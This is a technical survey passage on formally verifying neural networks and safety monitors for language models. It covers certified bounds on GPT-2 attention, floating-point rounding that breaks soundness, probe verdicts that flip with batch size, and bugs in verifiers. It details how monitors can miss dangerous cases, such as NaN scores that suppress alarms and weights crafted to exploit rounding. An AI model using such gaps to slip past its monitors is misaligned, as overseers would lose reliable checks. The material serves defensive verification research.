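Verification is harder when a guarantee has to cover texts of any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that it is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with a simplified form of attention that gives all the weight to one token, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. The paper also cites a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for softmax attention with numbers of unlimited precision. In that setting, no procedure can always give a correct answer, however long it runs.

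A deployed model has a maximum text length and a fixed number format, so it has finitely many inputs and the undecidability result does not apply. But a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens still gives about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that a sound verifier that runs the model without looking inside it may have to try every text. A practical verifier therefore has to use the weights to cover many texts at once.

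### Parameter counts and input regions

The annual verification competition tests general-purpose tools on one rented machine with at most one graphics card. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted tools in 2025. Eleven teams entered in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won both years. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a team's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

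The competition's vision transformers, which classify small photographs, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an older image network with 138 million parameters. In both cases, the verifier has to prove that the network's answer stays the same when someone slightly alters a chosen picture. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but size is a poor guide to how hard each task is, since some VGG-16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change and others the whole picture.

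The region determines how many ReLUs are unstable, which limits the number of cases to check. A network with a million ReLUs has at most 1,024 cases if only ten are unstable, while a network with a thousand ReLUs can have about 10³⁰ if a hundred are unstable. In the small network with two inputs, both ReLUs are unstable over the whole domain, and linear bounds give s ≤ 3. If x₁ varies only from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ only from −0.1 to 0.1, both ReLUs always receive positive numbers, so the score equals 2x₁ and the linear bound of 2 is exact.

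For text, a useful region has to contain other texts that people might write, and a verifier can fail to certify such a region even on a tiny model. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested models with two layers of width 64 on texts in which some words could be replaced by synonyms. For models with ordinary training, interval arithmetic certified none of the texts. The true share of texts that these models answer correctly for every choice of synonyms is between 0% and about 50%, and the analysis could not narrow that range.

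Some competition tools give up the worst-case guarantee on larger problems. In 2025, one of them, NNV, included a statistical method that works better on large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Researchers have also paid less attention to verifying transformers than other networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says the problem has been addressed "only sparingly so far".

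### Certifying attention in GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied set-based analysis to much larger language models, but over much smaller regions. They mostly tried to certify what happens inside the model rather than its output. They mainly asked whether a head always gives the most attention to the same token when every number in the text's embeddings can change by up to ε.

The verifier can answer this from the scores alone, without softmax. In the first layer, it expresses a rival token's score minus the leading token's score as a quadratic formula in symbols between −1 and 1. It then adds up the largest value that each term can take. Suppose the difference is

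−1 + 0.4e₁ − 0.2e₂² + 0.3e₁e₂.

The second term is at most 0.4, the third at most 0 and the fourth at most 0.3, so the difference is at most −0.3. The rival therefore never overtakes the leader. The true maximum is about −0.49, so the bound is sound but not exact. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before attention, which adds another error term.

For later layers, the method replaces all the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the actual text. Each number in the input then moves the activations in a fixed direction. A text of eight tokens in the smallest GPT-2 has 8 × 768 = 6,144 such directions. The method keeps the 128 with the largest effect and uses an error term to bound the others, along with the error of the approximation. Because it makes this approximation only once, the errors do not multiply from layer to layer. In the third layer of a four-layer test model, the new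 method certified 82.5% of cases at ε = 0.01, while layer-by-layer analysis certified none.

The table shows how often the method could certify that the same token keeps the most attention. The ceiling is the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor a targeted attack found a change. A sound method cannot certify more than this.

| Model | Parameters | Layer | ε | Certified | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
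| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 2 of 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 of 12 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 2 of 12 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 3 of 12 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 2 of 24 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 2 of 24 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

The gap between the certified share and the ceiling widens with depth and model size. On GPT-2 medium, the method took about 45 minutes for each eight-token text, which is far too slow for a monitor that runs alongside the model. The GPT-2 medium figures come from only three texts, and the figures for the third layer of GPT-2 small come from only one.

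Older methods did even worse. In the first GPT-2 medium row, intervals certified 10.7% of cases and CROWN only 0.8%. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than intervals, but here it bounded each of the 64 products in a score separately, while the interval method bounded their whole sum at once, which let some of the products cancel.

Zhang and colleagues also certified outputs. For GPT-2 small, they tried to show that the most likely next token, out of all 50,257 in the vocabulary, stays the same. They succeeded for 98% of texts at ε = 0.0005 and 40% at ε = 0.002, where at most 90% was possible. Each text took about 22 seconds.

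### Two heads with the same label

Certificates about attention can test explanations of how a model works. Researchers had previously labelled heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2 small's first layer "duplicate-token heads". When a name appears twice, such a head attends from the second mention to the first. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and checked whether small changes could redirect each head's attention.

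| | Head 1 | Head 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as described, no changes | 60% | 100% |
| Certified at ε = 0.0005 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Certified at ε = 0.001 | 0% | 95% |
| Certified at ε = 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows that the heads already differ on unaltered sentences, so anyone who examined all 60 would notice the difference, although the paper says that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal it. The certificates also suggest that head 1's attention is fragile even where it behaves as described, but a failed certificate alone does not prove that a small change can redirect it.

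Stable attention also doesn't indicate that a head is useful. The researchers tested which of two heads to remove from a synthetic model with 1,218 parameters. Removing either head left accuracy on unaltered inputs unchanged. One head's attention was provably more stable, but the task required a head that responds to the input, so they removed the stable one. Accuracy under attack then averaged 84.5% across 20 trained copies of the model, compared with 78.5% under a common rule based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the model is to each head's inputs.

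### Regions that contain only one text

The embedding gap affects these certificates too. In BERT-tiny, turning one token's embedding into another's requires changing at least one number by at least 0.030. The researchers' usual ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of that distance, so the certified region around a text contains no other text. The researchers did not report this distance for GPT-2.

If users can only enter text, such a certificate covers a single input, and running the model on that input gives the exact answer. The certificate is more useful against an attacker who can supply embeddings directly, or against small numerical disturbances. Enlarging the region until it reaches neighbouring tokens would only partly help because, as *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes, changes to embeddings can represent replaced words but not inserted, deleted or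 reordered ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a region that contains different sentences. It enclosed five paraphrases with the same number of tokens, which made it up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual box. In BERT-tiny's first layer, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other in 0% to 57%. This is closer to a guarantee about language, but it covers only the first layer of a very small model.

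### An error term estimated by sampling

For later layers, the verifier has to know how far the real network can depart from its linear approximation. For an activation f and a text x₀, the error is at most

ε × the maximum of ‖∇f(z) − ∇f(x₀)‖₁ over all z in the region.

Here ∇f lists how strongly f responds to each input, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the sizes of the differences. The researchers could not compute a tight value for this maximum, so they calculated the quantity at 30 points in the region and took the largest result. They then added an allowance for variation between the points and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

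The largest of 30 sampled values can never exceed the true maximum and is usually below it, so the estimate errs on the unsafe side. The safety factor may make up for this, but nothing proves that it does. An earlier draft used a factor of 1.5 in a similar estimate for GPT-2's next token. An attack changed the token in two certified cases, which showed that those certificates were false. The researchers raised the factor to 2, which reduced the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They then found no false certificates in 450 tests.

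Those tests used 150 texts, each at three values of ε. By the rule for statistical bounds, finding no failures in 150 independent texts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%. The tests could also reveal only failures that this attack can find.

The paper nevertheless calls all its certificates sound, because a proved bound on the error exists and is always larger than the sampled estimate. But the certificates for later layers use the estimate instead of the bound, so they are strong empirical evidence but do not meet the definition of a sound check. On a four-layer test model, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the proved bound, so switching to the bound would make the error term at least 75 times as large and would probably leave few certificates.

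One result for the first layer, which needs no sampled term, is also hard to reconcile with soundness. For GPT-2 small at ε = 0.005, the method certified that a token keeps at least a fifth of a head's attention in 85.4% of cases, but only 44.8% of cases withstood the attack. The paper explains that the attack found changes that break certified cases, which would make those certificates false. Alternatively, the two figures may measure different things.

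### Analysing a smaller substitute

Another approach is to replace the network with something smaller that covers all its behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, merge groups of neurons and give the merged neuron a range of possible weights. In the small two-input network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can become a single neuron:

h = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂), with w anywhere from −1 to 1, and s = 2h.

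For every input, some value of w gives the true score, so any bound that holds for all w also holds for the original network. Merging saves computation but loses precision. The merged network can reach a score of 4, so its bound is as loose as the interval bound.

Merging can also be unsound if the network uses a different function instead of ReLU. Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example with a function that halves negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The original network has two neurons with opposite signs, which feed separate outputs. After merging, both outputs depend on the same neuron and must have the same sign, so the merged network's possible outputs don't include the original's. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove which functions allow sound merging and show how to adapt the method for others.

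Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing a transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that updates a list of numbers as it reads each token. Algorithms for analysing such machines have existed for decades. The researchers first rewrite attention as two running totals, which each new token updates:

A = the sum of exp(score) × value, and B = the sum of exp(score).

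The output of attention is A/B. Both totals depend on the last token's query, so they have to be recomputed from scratch when the query changes.

The method builds the automaton from a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the combined text. If the table has a simple enough structure, a small automaton reproduces it exactly up to the chosen length. Otherwise the automaton approximates the table, with a bound on the error.

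The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, beginnings and endings of just two tokens require about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The construction covers a transformer with one layer, and the researchers have not tried it on a real model. They also propose a test of whether a model's outputs match an automaton, but it relies on random samples, so its guarantee is statistical.

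### Training networks that are easier to check

Designers can also change the network to suit the verifier. In certified training, the training program computes bounds as well as ordinary outputs and tries to reduce

(1 − κ) × (error on the actual output) + κ × (error on the worst output the bounds allow).

The program usually starts with κ near 0 and raises it gradually. Unlike the first term, the second rewards weights that keep the bounds tight, for example by leaving fewer ReLUs unstable. The chatbot filter and the robot controller described earlier both became much easier to verify after training of this general kind.

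Certified training usually lowers accuracy. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Networks with certified training classify a little over half of the photographs correctly, and for about 35% of the photographs, verifiers can prove that no permitted change would alter the network's correct answer. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them for changes of this size. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it lacked such a proof would flag about two thirds of the photographs even after certified training.

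The loss of accuracy has two causes. Some features that help on ordinary pictures are sensitive to small changes, so a robust network cannot rely on them. The network also has to avoid safe calculations that the verifier bounds poorly. Tighter verifiers should reduce the loss from the second cause but not the first.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A simpler way to make a network checkable is to limit how quickly its output can change. A danger score s has Lipschitz constant K if

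|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ K × ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If the score at x₀ is below the threshold t, every input closer to x₀ than (t − s(x₀))/K is safe. The monitor needs only one division at run time, and K is the same for every input.

The difficulty is finding a small K. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a sound value, but it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as possible. In Zhang and colleagues' four-layer test model, the layers have constants of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7, which multiply to about 57,000. If the score is 1 below the threshold, the guarantee covers only input changes of up to about 0.00002. Designers can instead constrain training so that each layer's constant, and therefore the product, stays at or below 1.

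Agarwal and colleagues object that such limits prevent attention from switching sharply from one token to another, which transformers often need it to do. A small Lipschitz constant forces attention to spread its weight more evenly. They cite earlier experiments in which networks lost accuracy and gained only very small certified regions. They add that distance between embeddings is a poor measure of difference between texts. For example, replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. If the two embeddings are 0.1 apart and the danger score should rise from 0 to 1, K has to be at least 10.

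These objections apply most strongly to limits on a whole language model. A designer could instead apply the limit only to a small monitor that reads the activations. This would bound how fast the monitor's score changes with the activations, but not how fast the activations change with the text.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

General-purpose verifiers don't use any information about what a network has learned, so a person who understands how the network works may be able to write a much shorter proof. Zhang and colleagues say the closest earlier work is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how accurate small transformers are at picking the largest of several numbers.

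Suppose the model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input. The most direct proof runs it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. If the model attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most, the prover can check these two steps separately. The first step requires comparing only 64² (4,096) pairs of numbers. The prover then has to bound the effect of everything in the weights that this explanation leaves out.

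One study compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Each part of the model contains small irregularities with no apparent structure, and a short proof must use the worst case for each one. These worst cases add up, even though the irregularities largely cancel in the real model.

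Such a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, while a measured error rate depends on a sample. A proved accuracy of 95% on four numbers would still allow up to about 840,000 wrong answers, and the proof might not identify them. To use the proof for a sound check, the prover would have to identify a set of inputs on which the model is always right, and the monitor would have to raise an alarm on all others.

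More recent work trains small transformers using only operations that automatic solvers can handle. Researchers then isolate the few connections responsible for one simple task, such as closing a quotation mark, and verify them exhaustively. Models the size of GPT-2 still train well with these operations, but solvers cannot yet verify them directly.

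## Making the guarantee hold for the model as deployed

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. So even if a proof shows that a danger score never exceeds 2.5 in exact arithmetic, the running model's score might. The verifier is also a program, so it rounds too and may contain bugs.

### The order of a sum

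Computers usually store numbers in floating point, as a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. The 64-bit format keeps 53 digits and the 32-bit format keeps 24. Language models often run in 16-bit formats, either float16, which keeps 11 digits, or bfloat16, which keeps 8 but covers a much wider range.

With 53 digits, a computer can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones. It has to round 2⁵³ + 1, and the usual rule rounds it to 2⁵³. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

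(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0,

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The correct answer is 1. If the computer rounds up instead, the first line gives 2. Precision also changes the result, since (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

Errors this large are rare, but small differences are common because each activation in a language model is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics card splits a long sum into parts and adds the partial results. The split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of requests the system processes together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how many other people are using the model.

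Rounding also changes the weights. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625. The verifier can easily avoid this problem by analysing the rounded weights, which are exact numbers, instead of the originals.

### Sound in theory but not in deployment

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of is sound for deployed networks. Let r(x) be the set of all outputs that the deployed network might produce for input x, given every order of operations that its hardware and software allow. A guarantee for the deployed network has to show that

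for every x in X and every z in r(x): z is safe.

Existing verifiers bound the output that exact arithmetic would give. A verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its range always contains the exact value. But the range may not contain the value the deployed network computes. If the verifier computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, no step needs rounding and its range is [1, 1]. A deployed network that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. If the verifier had used that order too, its range would have been [0, 2], which contains both results.

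Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can miss a deployed result under any fixed rounding rule if the deployed system may add numbers in any order. For some list of numbers and some order, interval arithmetic gives a range that excludes a possible result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not reliably give the lowest possible result. They also prove the same failure for zonotopes and show that CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic on a sum of fixed numbers. The proofs do not show how often verifiers miss deployed results on ordinary networks.

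They also prove that if the verifier follows the order that produces the lowest deployed result, its lower bound holds for every order. Likewise, if it follows the order that produces the highest result, its upper bound holds for every order. When the deployed system always uses one known order, the verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. This requires detailed knowledge of the system, and a software update or a new graphics card can change the order.

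In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't change the result. Every number is stored as a whole multiple of one small unit, so additions are exact as long as the total stays within range. Multiplications still need rounding, but the rounding error has a known maximum.

If the order is unknown, the verifier has to cover all orders. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. A sound check doesn't need the exact extreme, however, and numerical analysis has a standard bound that is easy to compute. In a sum of n numbers, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions, and each addition introduces a relative error of at most u. So for every order, provided no total exceeds the format's range,

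|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Adding 4,096 numbers in the 32-bit format produces an error of at most about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. If the hardware rounded every partial sum to bfloat16, the bound would be over eight million times that sum, which is too large to be useful. Adding in 32 bits and rounding only the final result to bfloat16 avoids this.

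### Leaving room for rounding

Suppose a designer can prove that rounding never changes the danger score by more than δ. Then the verifier can guarantee a deployed score of at most t by proving that the exact score is at most t − δ.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies this idea to checks that limit how fast a network's output can change. Such a check approves an input if the winning class leads every other class by more than K × ε, where K is the Lipschitz constant of that lead and ε is the largest change allowed in the input. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, since two almost identical inputs can round differently and give outputs a whole rounding step apart. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and requires

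lead > K × ε + δ,

where δ covers the rounding errors at the original input and at every input within ε of it.

An earlier certifier of this kind had a machine-checked proof and computed with exact fractions, but its theorem assumed that the network used exact arithmetic too. K usually overstates how much the output can change, and Murray tested whether this makes up for the rounding in three image classifiers that ran in 32 bits. For each classifier, a search found certified images whose classification changed after a change to the image of between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which the certificate had ruled out. At the distances people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around ordinary test images found no false certificates. Rounding therefore seems to have been harmless for these networks in normal use, but the certifier had not checked that.

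Someone who controls the weights can build a network that exploits the difference between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic used in deployment. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested approved at least one such network. Murray found that up to 7.9% of the certificates for another such network were false.

Murray's new certifier rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. It loses few certificates except on one set of small photographs, and running the network at higher precision before deployment recovers most of those. GPUPoly, an older tool that also allows for rounding, loses most of its certificates on most of the same networks when they run in 32 bits. The new method requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as the ReLU, so it can't handle the exponentials in a language model's attention.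 Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof.

Monitors that pair a region of activations with a proof about the later layers need a smaller margin for rounding error, because they read the activations that the deployed model computed. Rounding before the cut therefore cannot invalidate the guarantee. In the small two-input network, limits of 1.2 on h₁ and h₂ keep the exact score at or below 2.4, which is 0.1 below the threshold. Rounding the sum of h₁ and h₂ to 32 bits changes the score by about a ten-millionth. The monitor must read the same stored numbers that the later layers use, because a second run of the model could produce different ones.

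### Do probes change their verdicts?

Operators often train a probe with one batch size and precision and then use it with others. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on activations from three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or not and text messages as spam or not. Khatri ran the models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in 32-bit, float16 and bfloat16 arithmetic.

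Khatri also compared the verdicts that last-layer probes gave on the same example in two runs. When the probe read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. The table also shows the results after the model had generated 20 tokens, choosing the most likely token each time.

| Difference between the runs | Verdicts changed at the prompt | Verdicts changed at token 20 | Different token at position 20 |
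|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 32-bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% | 3.6% |
| Batch size, bfloat16 | 0.143% | 3.63% | 25.1% |
| 32-bit and bfloat16 | 0.117% | 4.37% | 31.7% |

Most of the later verdict changes occurred because the generated text had changed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. At token 20, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

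At token 20, 2.76% of verdicts changed between two runs, but overall accuracy typically differed by only 0.31 percentage points because the changes went in both directions about equally often and largely cancelled out. For a monitor that should never miss a dangerous case, a lost alarm matters even if a new alarm elsewhere offsets it in the average.

Diverging text alone does not break a sound monitor, because the monitor reads the actual run and its guarantee covers every text in the domain. But an auditor who checks a bfloat16 run by repeating it with a different batch size may judge a different answer from the one the user received. Khatri recommends either using software whose results do not depend on batch size or feeding the finished text through the model again in a fixed way before the probe reads it.

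These results come from small batches and fairly easy tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their cases are harder and lie closer to the threshold.

One combination, the Gemma model in float16, failed completely. Some activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and most of the recorded values became "not a number", a special value that marks an invalid result. Under the usual floating-point standard, the comparison s > t is false when s is "not a number", so a monitor with the rule "raise an alarm if s > t" would not raise an alarm on any of these runs. The rule "raise an alarm unless s ≤ t" gives the same result for ordinary numbers, but also raises an alarm for invalid ones.

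### Lowering the threshold of a probe

Suppose a designer has proved that every dangerous input scores at least 5 on a linear probe when the model runs with one fixed batch size. The operator then uses another. The probe's weights w have length 1, the activations h have length 100, and the new batch size changes the activations by 1.3% of their length. This is the median change that Khatri measured for Llama in bfloat16. The score can then move by at most

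|w·(h′ − h)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h′ − h‖ = 1 × 0.013 × 100 = 1.3.

A dangerous input that used to score 5 may now score 3.7, so the designer has to lower the threshold from just below 5 to just below 3.7, which causes more false alarms.

The score moves by the full 1.3 only if the change in the activations points exactly along w. Llama has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a change of this size in a random direction would typically move the score by only 1.3/√4096, or about 0.02. This helps explain why so few verdicts changed in Khatri's tests. The real changes tend to be larger in directions where the activations already vary a lot, so they are not entirely random.

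Even the larger correction is not sound, because 1.3% is a median and larger changes are common. At one early layer, the change for individual prompts was as high as about 3%, which could move the score by 3. That is only the largest change in a sample, and another prompt or graphics card could produce a larger one. A sound correction needs a proved upper limit on both the change and the length of the activations.

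### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier based on a correct theory can still give wrong answers because of a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice on difficult problems, because if one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a proof or a counterexample, there is no other result to check it against. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all the vision transformer problems in the annual competition, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound.

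In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to be robust around most of their examples but to give a wrong answer at certain chosen points. They attacked the networks with thousands of search steps from a thousand starting points, along with other methods, and kept only the points that no attack found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that reports a proof of robustness for one of these problems is wrong.

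Three of the four verifiers tested reported proofs of false properties. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of the false properties, including 19 of the 20 on vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an external solver, but the cause remained unknown.

In one of their two settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" the same ten false properties. Both relied on the same software library, which handled one kind of layer incorrectly. This layer averages the values in a small window that slides across an image. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it computed wrong bounds for other step sizes, without any warning. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. A reader should therefore check whether two verifiers share code before treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

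Passing the benchmark is only weak evidence that a verifier has no bugs, because the verifiers often ran out of time on these problems and so gave no answer to check.

### Wrong verdicts at the 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems and thirteen tools. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and five other tools had 28 in total, including one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. On the benchmark based on the chatbot filter, NeuralSAT received 86 penalties and nnenum received 54.

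These totals include both false proofs and false claims of a counterexample. False proofs matter more for a safety check because they can cause it to miss a dangerous case.

The competition can also miss false proofs. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool reported proofs for 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed most problems with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition cannot confirm this. Another tool, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, yet SobolBox reported 204 of them and received only two penalties of any kind.

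Rounding makes it harder to decide which tool is right when two disagree. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to a slightly weaker one. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers calculated the output themselves with a fixed version of standard software.

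Suppose a specification forbids scores above 2.5. If the organisers' software gives 2.51 for a submitted input, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If it gives 2.49995, the input is not quite a counterexample but is within the tolerance of 0.0001, so the tool that submitted it still receives full points and the tools that reported a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' software rounds too, so another computer could give a different result on a borderline case.

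### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too, by recording the cases it considered and the reason each one is safe. In the small network, branch and bound showed that s never exceeds 2.5 by splitting the inputs according to the signs of z₁ and z₂. The complete record needs only three rows:

| Case | Upper bound on s | Input limits to add together | Result |
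|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | s ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | s ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | s ≤ 2 |

A checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each formula follows from the weights and the rules for ReLUs, and that the inequalities add up to the stated result. The verifier has already found the cases and multipliers, so the checker can be a short program that uses exact fractions. A bug in the verifier could then slow the search or prevent a proof, but it could not make the checker accept a false one.

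This would also make it safer to use verifiers that nobody has examined closely. Two researchers created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It had no wrong results there, but a user who could check its proofs wouldn't need to rely on that record.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing proofs work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal for the competition. The proofs can become very long, since if a search splits a problem into a million cases, the proof must include a justification for each one.

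A checked proof still covers only exact arithmetic unless it allows for rounding. In this example, the checker would compare each result with 2.5 − δ instead of 2.5, and would need a proof that rounding on the deployed hardware never changes the score by more than δ.

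## Choosing what to give up when no full proof is possible

Nobody can yet build a sound check for a danger such as deception in a large language model. The danger has no exact definition, the computed bounds are too loose, or the verifier runs out of time. A designer who still wants some assurance has to give something up, and that choice determines which dangerous cases the check can miss.

| What the designer gives up | What the check still guarantees | What can still get through |
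|---|---|---|
| Part of the domain | No misses on the remaining inputs | Dangerous inputs outside the domain |
| Part of the specification | No misses of a simpler danger | Dangers that the simpler rule leaves out |
| Some features of the system, declared in advance | No misses unless those features play a part | Cases that involve those features |
| Certainty | A limit on how often misses occur | Misses, up to that rate |
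| The limit itself | Nothing | Any case, although the estimate may be close |

### A smaller domain or a simpler danger

If the proof that a monitor is sound covers only texts of up to 1,000 words, the designer can make the monitor raise an alarm on every longer text. The monitor is then sound for texts of any length, and the only drawback is false alarms on long harmless texts. This works whenever a program can test whether the proof covers an input.

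*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks only a language model's most likely answers. The tool starts from one prompt and, at each step, keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level or it has kept a chosen number. A model checker, a program that analyses every state of a finite system, then calculates the exact probability that these answers contain, for example, biased language.

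For the Gemma model, three tokens were enough on average to cover 90% of the probability at each step. If the tool keeps exactly 90% each time, the answers it has analysed after ten tokens have a total probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If none of them is biased, the tool calculates a zero probability of bias, but the true probability could be as high as 65%. An operator can close this gap by restricting the model to the tokens the tool kept, since the analysis then covers every answer the model can give to that prompt.

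Simplifying the specification is riskier, because no run-time test can detect a danger that the simplified rule leaves out. The designer should therefore guarantee only that the rule holds ("no answer contains these words"), not that the danger is absent.

### Gaps that the designer declares

Most practical program analysers leave out parts of the programming language. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that avoided deliberately unsound choices. A typical gap is JavaScript's "eval" command, which runs any text as program code. Many analysers assume that this code does nothing, because a sound analyser would have to assume that it could do anything, and could then prove very little about the rest of the program.

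Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it handles most language features soundly but leaves out specific ones known to experts. They ask developers to declare these gaps and measure their effect. An analysis that is "sound except for eval" offers little assurance if most of the programs it analyses use eval in important ways. Very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval entirely. Astrée, the analyser that Airbus used, avoids many such gaps by covering a narrower family of programs.

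Designers of extended static checkers more readily accept some missed errors in exchange for far fewer false alarms. These tools, first built for the languages Modula-3 and Java, look for errors such as division by zero, using conditions that programmers write for each procedure. They usually analyse one procedure at a time.

By this definition, a neural network verifier that assumes exact arithmetic is soundy if its developers disclose that assumption, and so are the GPT-2 certificates that rely on a sampled error term. But these gaps are harder to manage than eval, because a programmer can search for eval and inspect each use, while nobody can tell from a run of GPT-2 whether the sampled error term was too small. A declared gap does the least harm when the monitor can detect the cases that fall into it. For example, a check that covers only text can raise an alarm on any request that includes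 an image.

### A limit on the rate of harm

A tester who cannot prove that a model never gives a harmful answer can estimate how often it does. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 answers independently and none is harmful. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for an unknown rate, then runs from zero to

1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

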